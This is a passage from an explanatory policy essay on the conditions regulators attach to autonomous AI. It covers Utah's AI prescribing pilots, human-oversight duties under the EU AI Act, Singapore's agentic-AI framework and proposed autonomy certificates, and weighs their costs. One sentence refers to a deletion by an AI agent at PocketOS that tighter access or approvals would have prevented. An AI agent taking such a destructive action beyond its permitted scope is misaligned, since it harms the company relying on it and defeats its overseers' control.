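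In October, Utah extended the experiment by approving an AI system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Choosing a new drug takes more judgement than renewing an old one, so Doctronic's results are weak evidence for approving Nolla's system, which needs its own track record.

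### Rules for AI agents

The closest thing to a general legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can have a loan, so the software company's bug-fixing agent would probably fall outside it. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

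- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers have postponed the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

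Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally allows an AI system to act without a person approving each decision, as long as somebody can intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. High accuracy doesn't exempt a system from oversight, since the Act treats accuracy as a separate requirement.

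The article's weakness is that it covers what overseers are able to do but doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Knowing about automation bias doesn't remove it, so a bank could provide a training course, a manual and a stop button without knowing whether its staff ever stop a bad decision.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance specifically for agents. The guidance advises companies to consider what an agent could damage before choosing its task, to limit its tools and data to what the task requires, and to give it an identity so that they can trace its actions. Under the framework, a person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and companies should check periodically that these approvals still work. Companies should also test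 the agent, introduce it gradually, monitor it afterwards, and tell users what it may do and who is responsible for it.

An ordinary company would find this advice more useful than Article 14. Following it on either access or approvals would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But a company that ignores the framework faces no penalty.

#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates for agents that would work more like driving licences. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of an agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. After running its own tests, it would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools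 and setting.

The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Suppose the software company's agent has a level-4 certificate, so an engineer still has to approve each release. When the supplier brings out a stronger model, its higher test score doesn't raise the agent's level, and the old certificate no longer applies. If new models arrive every 11 weeks and renewal takes four, the company can use each model for only seven weeks before the next one comes out. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, which would rarely cover a new model.

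Certificates also wouldn't limit harm directly. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing one click of approval for a risky task can be about as dangerous as one needing none. A level-4 certificate would therefore reassure customers only if they also knew what the agent can access and how carefully its users review actions before approving them. The proposal doesn't settle who compensates people harmed by a certified agent, or whether the agent would lose its certificate after an accident.

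The table compares all of these approaches.

| Approach | What good performance can't replace | Who answers for harm | How authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act (mostly not in force) | A reputable, solvent company that discloses safety information | Insurer pays first, then recovers from whoever was at fault | Government suspends or withdraws authorisation |
| California permits | Insurance, emergency plans and honest reporting | The company, under ordinary liability law | DMV suspends or revokes a permit |
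| Eye diagnosis (2018) | Use only for approved patients, with the approved camera | The maker, by its own promise | FDA orders a recall or withdraws permission |
| Utah renewals | A restricted drug list and identity checks | The company, which patients can sue | Either side can end the contract at any time |
| EU Article 14 (from December 2027) | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Depends on other laws | Authorities order the system off the market |
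| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Limited access, named responsibilities and human approval of risky actions | The companies involved, under existing law | The company stops its own agent |
| Autonomy certificates (proposed) | Outside tests of how the agent involves its user | Not settled | Certificate lapses when the agent or its setting changes |

### Do the conditions cost lives or protect incumbents?

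Supporters of the performance view object that such conditions keep useful systems away from people who need them, and the eye test gives them good evidence. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 young people who had diabetes. One group could have an AI eye exam during an ordinary clinic visit, and the other got a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second. The trial did not measure cases of blindness, but a regulator who delayed such a system for a year would leave many patients unexamined.

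In Utah the possible benefit is large but poorly measured. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. If both figures are right, Utah's share of the deaths from friction, by population, would be nearly 400 a year. The pilot could prevent only some of them, because Pavelle's definition of friction includes being unable to afford medicine, and because Utah's pharmacists can already give many patients an emergency refill, often for 30 days.

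Some conditions are much more burdensome than others. A doctor's review takes up the doctor's time and may slightly delay the patient's medicine, but she still gets it. Requiring a full medical record would have been a much greater burden, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the state worried that the requirement would shut out people who most needed the service. As a compromise, it chose to recommend that patients share their records or have a free video appointment, and to record their reasons if they refuse. Deleting the malpractice clause would not delay any prescriptions.

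*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimates how much testing medical devices should undergo before approval by comparing the markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in the United States and the European Union. The US required longer trials, so doctors there got new stents later but knew more about them. Grennan and Town estimated that the US requirements were close to the best balance between early access and better information, and that Europe would have gained from more testing before approval. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, because a stent doesn't change after approval and a surgeon can't easily remove it. But it counts against the idea that regulators of life-saving technology always demand too much.

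The objection about incumbents is partly right. If meeting the UK's requirements cost a company £2 million, that would be £20,000 per car for a start-up with 100 cars and £200 per car for a rival with 10,000. Ariel Stern found a similar problem for newcomers in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017). The first company to bring a new type of medical device to the FDA waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed it, and small companies were less likely to go first. However, the extra delay had little to do with how new the technology was, and it shrank once the FDA published objective guidelines. IDx's authorisation helped later companies in this way by creating a category with published requirements, and the FDA cleared a competing eye test from the smaller company Eyenuk in 2020.

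Wealth is also a poor guide to whether a company deserves trust. General Motors owned most of Cruise and could have passed almost any test of financial standing, but Cruise still gave federal investigators a false report. A regulator concerned mainly that injured people get paid could accept insurance, as California does, which a start-up can buy without a wealthy owner.
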